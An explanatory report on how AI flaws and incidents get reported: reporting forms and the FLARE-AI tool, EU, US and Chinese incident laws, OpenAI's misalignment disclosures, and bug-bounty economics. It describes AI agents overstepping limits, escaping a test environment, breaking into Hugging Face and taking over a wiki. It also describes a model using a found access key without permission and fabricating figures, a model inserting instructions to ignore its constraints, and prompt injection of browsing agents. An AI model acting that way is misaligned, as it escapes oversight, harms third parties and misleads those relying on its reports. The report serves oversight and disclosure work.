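Longpre and colleagues compared the six systems in the table with four run by AI developers, Mozilla's 0DIN bounty and CISA's form for cyber incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest came from incident databases, coordination bodies, bounty platforms, and safety and policy groups. Most of the experts were North American or European, so their complaints may not apply elsewhere. The research team included people from Google, CERT and the organisation behind AVID. This gave them unusually good access, but some of the forms they reviewed were their own employers'.

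The study identifies five design problems, one of which is that people don't know where to report. Many AI researchers had never heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels, and they were even less aware of CERT and CISA. Those who found a form often couldn't tell whether they could stay anonymous or publish their findings later. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's vulnerability form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Someone who works for one developer and spots a flaw in another's product might well want to stay anonymous.

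The scope of reporting channels can also be unclear. OpenAI has several forms that can cover the same problem, and Google describes four kinds of prompt attack but its bounty accepts only three. The organisations' records are hard to combine because each has its own categories of harm. Anyone counting cases of a particular harm across registers would first have to decide which categories meant the same thing.

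The forms also differ widely in length and in how much information they collect. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields and MITRE ATLAS's has 53. Recipients want detail because it speeds up triage, while researchers told the group that long forms would discourage people from reporting. But the number of fields is a poor guide to how much a form collects. By the study's count, OpenAI's seven fields cover 11 kinds of information and MITRE's 53 cover only 19, fewer than the OECD's form covers with 29 fields. A well-designed form could be much shorter than MITRE's without losing much information.

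Most reporting forms have a field for only the model's name, or a blank box with no list of the details developers need. To reproduce a problem with Claude, Anthropic's engineers also need to know which version the reporter used and how they accessed it, because Anthropic's website, its API and another company's code editor may each use different settings.

The fourth problem is that reports rarely reach other organisations. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organisations, including the Google and Anthropic forms and OpenAI's bounty. Yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public. Recipients consider this information essential for setting priorities, since attackers can use a public jailbreak straight away.

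### The special problem of illegal images

The fifth problem concerns sexual images of children, including images made by AI. In some places, possessing or sending such an image is a crime, whatever the motive. A user who follows the usual advice to attach the offending output could therefore commit a crime, and so could the operator of a database that accepts the file.

Of the 12 forms, only the AI Incident Database's gives guidance on this. Google directs people to a separate process for illegal content. Child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted recommended splitting the report in two. The finder would send any evidence to a specialised body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The finder would also send the developer and others a separate report that identifies the model and contains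 nothing sensitive.

FLARE-AI, the group's reporting system, follows the first half of this advice. It asks about such material at the start, directs the user to the right authorities and blocks the ordinary submission. This keeps illegal images out of the system, but the developer may not hear about the problem unless an authority passes it on. The second report, which could have been little more than the model's name and a ticked box, would have informed the developer.

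### How FLARE-AI classifies and routes a report

Suppose a researcher discovers that text hidden in a web page can hijack two companies' browsing agents. In response to FLARE-AI's questions, she says that the flaw hasn't yet caused harm, that someone could use it maliciously and that it doesn't involve child sexual abuse material. She then gets a vulnerability form with questions about what an attacker would need. Someone reporting a biased model answer wouldn't see those questions. Other combinations of answers lead to forms for incidents, security incidents and hazards.

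She has to complete only six fields, although the full version has up to 30. Once she selects the two products, the form shows the companies' policies to help her identify which rule the behaviour breaks. At the end she can download the report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so she can stop there and send the report herself.

She can instead choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The software suggests both developers, because she named their products, and CERT/CC, because the report describes a vulnerability. It can also convert the report into a particular recipient's layout. She fills in one form instead of the three or four she might otherwise have needed.

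This should save time for anyone whose flaw affects several companies. Nobody has measured whether it leads to more reports, quicker triage or better coordination, and Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future work. Their evidence is feedback from security researchers who used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. It exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers fixed. But people testing a prototype at its designers' request are likely to be more patient than busy outsiders with a flaw to report.

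Making reports easier to send could also create more work for the people who receive them. Some of the researchers warned that near-identical reports, which differ only in the wording of a prompt, could flood the system, and suggested using software to detect close matches. If a hundred people each send a minor variant of one jailbreak to ten recipients, those recipients have a thousand reports to sort between them.

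FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. Some of its recipients can forward reports to regulators, but a company with a legal duty to report has to use the official route.

### What the EU requires of developers

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

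Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Commission has published a template for these reports. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, which the Commission has made clear, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible.

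Article 73 sets a separate duty for providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in medicine and hiring. They must notify national authorities within 15 days of learning about a serious incident, or within ten if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, a Polish guide to the rules, explains that a company can send an incomplete report and add to it later, so it can't wait for a long internal investigation to finish. The European Commission has drafted guidance on this duty and wants it to match the OECD's monitor and reporting framework.

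Article 73 will have little practical effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed those rules to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028.

The Act's definition of a serious incident excludes most of what bounty researchers find. As DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes it, the system must have led "directly or indirectly" to one of the following:

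- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A jailbreak that nobody has used to hurt anyone doesn't meet this test, however dangerous it might be. DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. It could be very hard to decide whether a chatbot's advice "indirectly" led to a death, especially if the user had also consulted other sources.

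Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models promise to make a first report within two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They also promise to monitor their models after release. The code suggests ways to do this, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties, but a developer can comply without offering a bounty.

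In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Both companies told the European Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which cites Reuters. On 2 August, the AI Office gained powers to enforce the EU's AI rules, including fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

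Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act covered the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. A case from spring 2026 supports their concern. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI knew but chose not to disclose it. The code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents fits neither category neatly. The damage to an abandoned website was presumably small, but regulators would still have good reason to want to know that a company's agents were using other people's property without permission.

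### Complaints from the public and from insiders

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three ways to report to the EU's AI Office. One is a complaints tool that anyone can use to report a suspected violation by a provider or user of an AI system under the Office's authority. Complainants must give their name and contact details, and the Office may forward the complaint to a national regulator. Another is a whistleblower tool for people with inside knowledge, such as engineers and contractors. It lets them stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

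The third route is for companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model. They can complain if they suspect the model's provider has broken its obligations, including the duty to report serious incidents, but they have to identify themselves and make a reasoned case.

Ordinary users can't do the same, because the public tool excludes the obligations on general-purpose models. A ChatGPT user who suspected OpenAI of hiding a serious incident couldn't use the tool to make a formal complaint about it. An employee could use the whistleblower route, and a business that had built an app on the model could use the one for companies. This division makes some sense because a member of the public would rarely know what a developer had reported, though a user might know if their own accident had been left out.

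All of these complaints concern breaches of the law. Someone who only wants a flaw fixed should normally go to the developer or a coordinator as well, since a regulator may spend months deciding whether anyone has broken a rule.

### California, New York and China

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The Office must also provide a channel for members of the public to report critical safety incidents.

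The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception can count without any injury, but only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers will have to judge when odd behaviour meets that standard, and they may be tempted to judge in their own favour.

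OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the European code. It lists investigations of serious incidents and critical safety incidents, "if applicable", among the sources for OpenAI's risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a tighter deadline than California's.

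China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to offer a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and time limits, and respond to the person who complained. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The duty to respond would help people like the campaigners who sent OpenAI 20 reports and received one reply. But Chinese law bans much political speech, so users can also report a chatbot through the same channel for an answer that would be lawful elsewhere.

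### OpenAI's framework for its own incidents

When Reuters revealed the German wiki episode in early September 2026, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI then promised to write criteria for such cases. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

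Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it has set no timetable for complex cases. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), so the most serious incidents have no deadline. The lack of a deadline is understandable if an investigation involves another company's systems, but OpenAI could still commit to a short first notice, like the one in the European code.

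The published reports explain what happened, what harm it caused and how OpenAI found out. In one case, an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue long tasks, adding instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 examples of this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In another case, a model looking for earnings figures found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.

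All six cases came from training or evaluation inside OpenAI, where no user or bounty researcher could have reported them, so the framework covers failures that outside reporting channels would miss. But it depends on OpenAI's willingness to use it, and technical staff decide whether a flagged case becomes public. OpenAI presented the six cases as observations from the previous six months, although the earliest dates from October 2025.

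OpenAI described the cases it disclosed as an initial set that didn't reflect the full range or severity of incidents, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Readers therefore can't use them to estimate how often its models misbehave. Global News also reports that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software service, only after outsiders reported them publicly.

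OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is right that the whole industry lacks a standard. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months after they happened. OpenAI also says it would like serious incidents to be reported to the US government, and it is working on proposals for how to do this.

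### How widely to share an unpatched flaw

OpenAI plans to disclose some incidents before it finishes investigating or fixing them, if doing so would help other researchers. Rai reports that security and legal requirements take priority in serious cases involving third parties. The same choice between warning people early and keeping a flaw quiet arises whenever a report could go to several organisations.

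The case for sharing reports is strongest when several products have the same weakness. An attacker with a jailbreak for one chatbot can try it on all the others in an afternoon, so keeping it secret from rival developers does little to slow the attacker down.

Each extra recipient adds a risk that the report will leak. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it before a fix was ready, sending it to 12 recipients would carry about an 11% risk of a leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unpatched flaws would be an attractive target. They respond that FLARE-AI is voluntary and does not store reports centrally. However, their technical appendix describes functions that let recipients retrieve, filter and bulk-export reports. Someone must hold the reports for those functions to work, and will need to protect them.

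Sharing the details is worth the risk when the recipient can act on them. Another affected developer can repair its product, and a coordinator can find developers the reporter has missed. A public register can do neither, so it doesn't need a working jailbreak before the flaw is fixed. The appendix makes the same distinction, with databases receiving only public information and developers receiving full technical details. Secrecy may achieve less if people have already downloaded the flawed model, because the developer can't repair their copies.

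Many AI flaws are of no use to an attacker. For example, evidence that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Polish than in English can go to every developer and register at once, and users would benefit from knowing immediately. The same applies to an incident already in the news, unless the account includes instructions for repeating an attack. Developers who treat every report as a security secret are applying the rules for the most dangerous cases to all of them.

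The Frontier Model Forum's members could also be more open about what they exchange without revealing the technical details of the flaws. For each flaw they pass on, they could publish a record like the one in CERT/CC's notice on Inception, listing the companies contacted, the dates and any replies.

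## How volumes, payments and deadlines compare with software bounties

Software bounties publish enough figures for outsiders to estimate how many reports arrive, how many are valid and what they earn, but AI safety programmes publish very few. OpenAI runs both kinds, so its programmes are the easiest to compare. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Its safety bounty had rewarded two a few days after opening, and six by the time the Effective Altruism Forum post criticised it.

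The security bounty started much faster. Pringle counted 14 flaws about a day after its launch, and The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported 50 by mid-June 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* gives a total of 209 for March 2025, which implies fewer than eight a month after the first rush. The pace may have slowed because early participants had found the easy bugs. Over the following year the rate rose to about 17 a month. By then OpenAI had released more products and raised its top reward, and researchers had better AI tools, but the totals aren't enough to tell which of these mattered.

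curl publishes unusually full figures for a software project. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, and earlier posts on his blog, reports that its bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities between 2019 and January 2026. The table compares the two fields.

| Figure | Software bounties | AI safety programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | curl: more than one a day in 2026 | No running totals; 113 in Anthropic's 2024 round |
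| Share accepted | curl: over 15% in earlier years, under 5% in 2025 | Not published |
| Number rewarded | OpenAI security bounty: 409 in three years | OpenAI safety bounty: two at first, later six. Anthropic's current programme: not published |
| Average reward | OpenAI security bounty: $590.95 over three months | OpenAI safety bounty: $500, from two rewards |
| Total paid | Google: $17.1 million in 2025 | Only for finished rounds, such as $95,000 in Anthropic's 2024 round |
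| Time to a first answer | curl: usually within an hour in 2025 | Not published |
| Time to a fix | curl's certificate flaw: 11 days | Known only for single cases |

### What a typical report earns

The two averages for OpenAI come from Bugcrowd, as reported by DIGIT. Bugcrowd is an interested party because it runs both programmes and makes its money from bounties, though an average as low as $590.95 does little to promote its business. That average is also lower than the $786 that The Record gave for mid-2023. If every one of the 409 rewards had been $786, OpenAI would have spent about $320,000 in three years, which is less than Google paid at a single event.

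That event was an invite-only hacking session on AI products in Tokyo in April 2025. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, participants filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 a report. Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports at a similar event for its cloud products, or about $12,300 each. Rewards outside these events can be much smaller. In 2024, Google paid over $290,000 for more than 250 valid reports to its abuse programme, which then included AI problems, or about $1,160 each (Google, 2025).

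Google paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers across all its programmes in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 researchers in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. The 2025 average was nearly $23,000 per researcher, though a few very large rewards can raise such an average considerably. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts AI-related payments at $890,000, including $350,000 from the dedicated AI programme, which opened in October. SecurityWeek attributes the whole $890,000 to that programme. Even if Google paid it all in 2025, AI accounted for only about 5% of the year's total.

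OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports and values reliable demonstrations that isolate the bug and show its effect. Researchers can also earn loyalty bonuses that grow as they move up five tiers.

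OpenAI had already raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. The $20,000 top reward in its November 2025 rules was presumably the limit for ordinary critical findings. The more recent rise therefore matters most to people who find serious but not exceptional bugs. It may do little for those who find minor ones, and most rewards in the bounty's first days were only $200 to $300.

### What an hour of jailbreaking is worth

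Someone deciding whether to enter an invited challenge can estimate their expected hourly wage by multiplying the prize by their chance of winning and dividing by the hours of work. A 5% chance of winning $25,000 for 100 hours of work comes to $12.50 an hour. Doubling the prize, as OpenAI did in its biology programme, raises this to $25 an hour if the chance of winning stays the same. That chance might fall, because a larger prize attracts more competitors, and one of them may report the same technique first.

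An expected wage also doesn't show the risk. Nineteen out of 20 people in this example would earn nothing for two and a half weeks of full-time work, unless OpenAI paid them for partial success. People with another income can accept those odds more easily than people who live on bounties.

The biggest unknown is how hard the safeguard is to break. In the later rounds, universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's oldest classifier design took an average of 27 hours to find. If that includes the time of people who failed, a $25,000 prize was worth over $900 an hour. In the public demonstration of February 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours finding one accepted universal jailbreak. At that rate, Anthropic's current top prize of $35,000 would be worth about $9.50 an hour.

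As a developer improves its safeguards, it has to raise its prizes to keep the same people interested. Otherwise, reports may stop coming in because skilled attackers have found better-paid work, and the developer could easily mistake this for evidence of a strong defence.

### What bounty hunters want, and whether they find anything new

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul and colleagues asked 56 software bounty hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the answers and interviewed 24. Rewards and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, while reputation was among the least important. Scope was the biggest difference between programmes. The worst problems were with communication, such as unresponsive companies and disputes over reports.

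If people who test language models feel the same way, they will dislike the biology programmes' narrow scope and the limits on discussing what they learned. They will like the large prizes and, in Anthropic's case, the free access to the model. There is less evidence about AI testers themselves. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), which draws on interviews with dozens of people who attack language models, lists curiosity and fun among their motives. Interviews like these can't show how many testers would stop if nobody paid them.

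*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, examined three years of bounty payments for Chrome and Firefox. Google had spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards, and Mozilla about $570,000 on 190. The bounties accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. The researchers concluded that the cost of the programs compared well with that of hiring full-time staff.

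In-house testing had missed those bugs when outsiders reported them, but the companies might have found them later. A stronger argument for bounties is that outsiders look for different things. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), by Atefi and colleagues, compared vulnerabilities in the same two browsers and found notable differences between those found by outside hunters, internal teams and real attackers. Outsiders therefore complemented the internal teams, although Atefi and colleagues wanted outsiders to focus more on the types that attackers exploit. Repeating the study for jailbreaks would require the developers' internal findings as well as outside reports, and the developers keep nearly all of both private.

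### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

Language models have changed software bounties by making plausible reports easy to produce. curl's average reward was about $1,150. If a machine-written report had a 1% chance of earning that, it would be worth $11.50 on average, and someone who produced one every five minutes would average $138 an hour. If the maintainers needed an hour to check each report, they would spend 100 hours for every real vulnerability. The success rate and the times are invented, but the example shows why a bounty can attract bad reports even when almost all of them fail.

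Something similar happened to curl. Stenberg writes that over 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he first tried asking reporters whether they had used AI. A few answered honestly, but then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but too many bad reports still arrived, and the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

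Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the problem. But Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports, and according to HackerOne's figures, their volumes stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. Reports to curl fell substantially after it dropped its rewards, but it had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to the money. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

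Other programmes closed or tightened their rules during 2026:

- The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped accepting new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek.
- Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty in April after what it called a "massive increase of low-quality reports".
- Google began asking for stronger proof in its open-source programme in March, as CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) describes. On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities there until at least early 2027, and told ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* readers and other researchers alike, through a public statement, that most automated submissions were invalid.
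- Intel suspended a bounty that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* notes that Intel hasn't confirmed AI reports as the reason.

The platforms have seen the same thing on a larger scale. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports Bugcrowd's claim that submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, reported a rise in better AI-assisted work and warned against dismissing it. HackerOne offers customers software for validating reports, so it gains if customers keep their bounties open and need help with the volume.

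Companies that still pay bounties increasingly want proof that a bug is real. Google has cut many Chrome rewards while raising some for Android. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes the company's request for concise reports that contain only a way to reproduce the bug and the files needed to check it. Requiring a working demonstration screens out the long reports that language models can write about bugs that don't exist.

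### Real bugs that arrive faster than repairs

When Stenberg wrote *The pressure*, curl was receiving better reports than ever, but at twice the rate of 2025. Midway through one release cycle, the team had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Every vulnerability of the last few years had been low or medium in severity, but each one still needed a patch and an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

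Large companies are finding more bugs too. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its monthly update in March 2026 and 966 in September's. Microsoft started using Anthropic's Mythos model around April. According to CNA, Anthropic's Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic, which sells the model, got that total by surveying some of its partners and thinks the true number is far higher.

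Anthropic (2026) publishes more detail about its own search of open-source software. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. That is far higher than curl's 5%, but Anthropic hired the firms, and their count includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step. It had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, over 3,000 of them without outside review, and knew of 629 patches.

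### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

In November 2026, Anthropic decided to give maintainers less time before it discloses vulnerabilities, and cut the deadline for serious bugs to 30 days. The changes apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027 (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

| Step | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high- or critical-severity bug | 90 days | 30 days |
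| Publishing any other bug | 90 days | 45 days |
| Going to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

The limit stays at seven days for bugs that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress, and the company will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

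Anthropic's main argument is that keeping a bug secret for 90 days made sense when two people were unlikely to find it independently, but an attacker's model may now find the same bug as Claude. If attackers had a 20% chance of finding a given bug each month, they would have a 49% chance of finding it within three months, so a long embargo would protect users poorly. At 1% a month, the three-month chance would be only 3%. Anthropic says that such rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, but it hasn't published a rate.

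A shorter deadline also helps only if maintainers meet it. If a repair takes three months, publishing after one month gives attackers two months to use the bug. Anthropic's record suggests that many repairs will be late. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, cited 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed as of 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for those vulnerabilities, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some of the unpatched reports may be mistaken or unimportant, but the rest had gone far longer than 30 days without a known patch.

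Anthropic points out that models now help to write fixes, and it supplies a suggested patch where it can. However, in tests by 1Password's researchers, which TechRadar also describes, almost half of the AI-written patches left at least one existing route of attack open, and only 26% were clean. The models did much better when the researchers gave them proper background information, which a project's maintainers are well placed to provide.

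Anthropic has also struggled to meet its own deadlines. Within weeks of the dashboard's launch, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, complained that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication. In November Anthropic was still holding overdue reports on serious bugs, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. Few other finders have relaxed their deadlines this much. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, kept its 90-day limit when it revised its policy in 2025. Schneier explains in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* that the team instead chose to announce within a week which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire.

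### Which pressures reach jailbreak and output reports

The clearest evidence that payment can flood an AI programme with reports comes from the OLMo trial, where small awards led participants to mass-produce jailbreaks. More recent evidence is indirect. Anthropic's security bounty requires a working demonstration and lets staff close machine-written reports that are false or theoretical, which suggests that it receives some. At OpenAI, one team triages the security and safety bounties, so a flood of bad software reports could delay good reports about hijacked agents. Neither company has published figures that would show whether this has happened.

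Invited challenges are better protected against worthless reports than most software bounties. Applicants need approval, and a program can run a submitted prompt against the fixed questions before anyone reads the report. A public safety bounty is more exposed because a person has to judge whether the claimed harm is plausible, and language models are good at making claims sound plausible.

Output-reporting channels don't pay for reports, so people have little financial reason to fake them. Duplicates are also more useful than in software bounties, where they mostly waste a triager's time. A second complaint about the same odd answer helps a developer tell a real fault from one user's dissatisfaction.

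People probably independently find the same jailbreaks in weakly defended models at least as often as they find the same software bugs. FAR.AI cheaply found hundreds of jailbreaks by combining public techniques, and anyone else could run a similar search.

Shorter deadlines haven't been applied to jailbreaks. Anthropic's new policy generally doesn't cover flaws that outsiders report to the company, and the secrecy rules of its model safety bounty have no time limit. Anthropic expects a volunteer maintainer to fix a serious bug within a month but sets itself no deadline for publishing a jailbreak. Even if jailbreaks have to stay secret, it could publish the number of reports and how long fixes took.

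Public records of software flaws won't fill this gap. OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers to technical security vulnerabilities that outsiders report (OpenAI, 2025), but a jailbreak that exposes no data and damages no system would not normally get one.

Anthropic already publishes a hash for each software bug it plans to report. The hash is a short code computed from the bug's details that reveals nothing about them. When the details are published, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered them. Anthropic adds the severity and status as the report progresses. A similar ledger for jailbreaks could show when each report arrived and whether the developer had fixed the jailbreak, while keeping the prompt and answers private.
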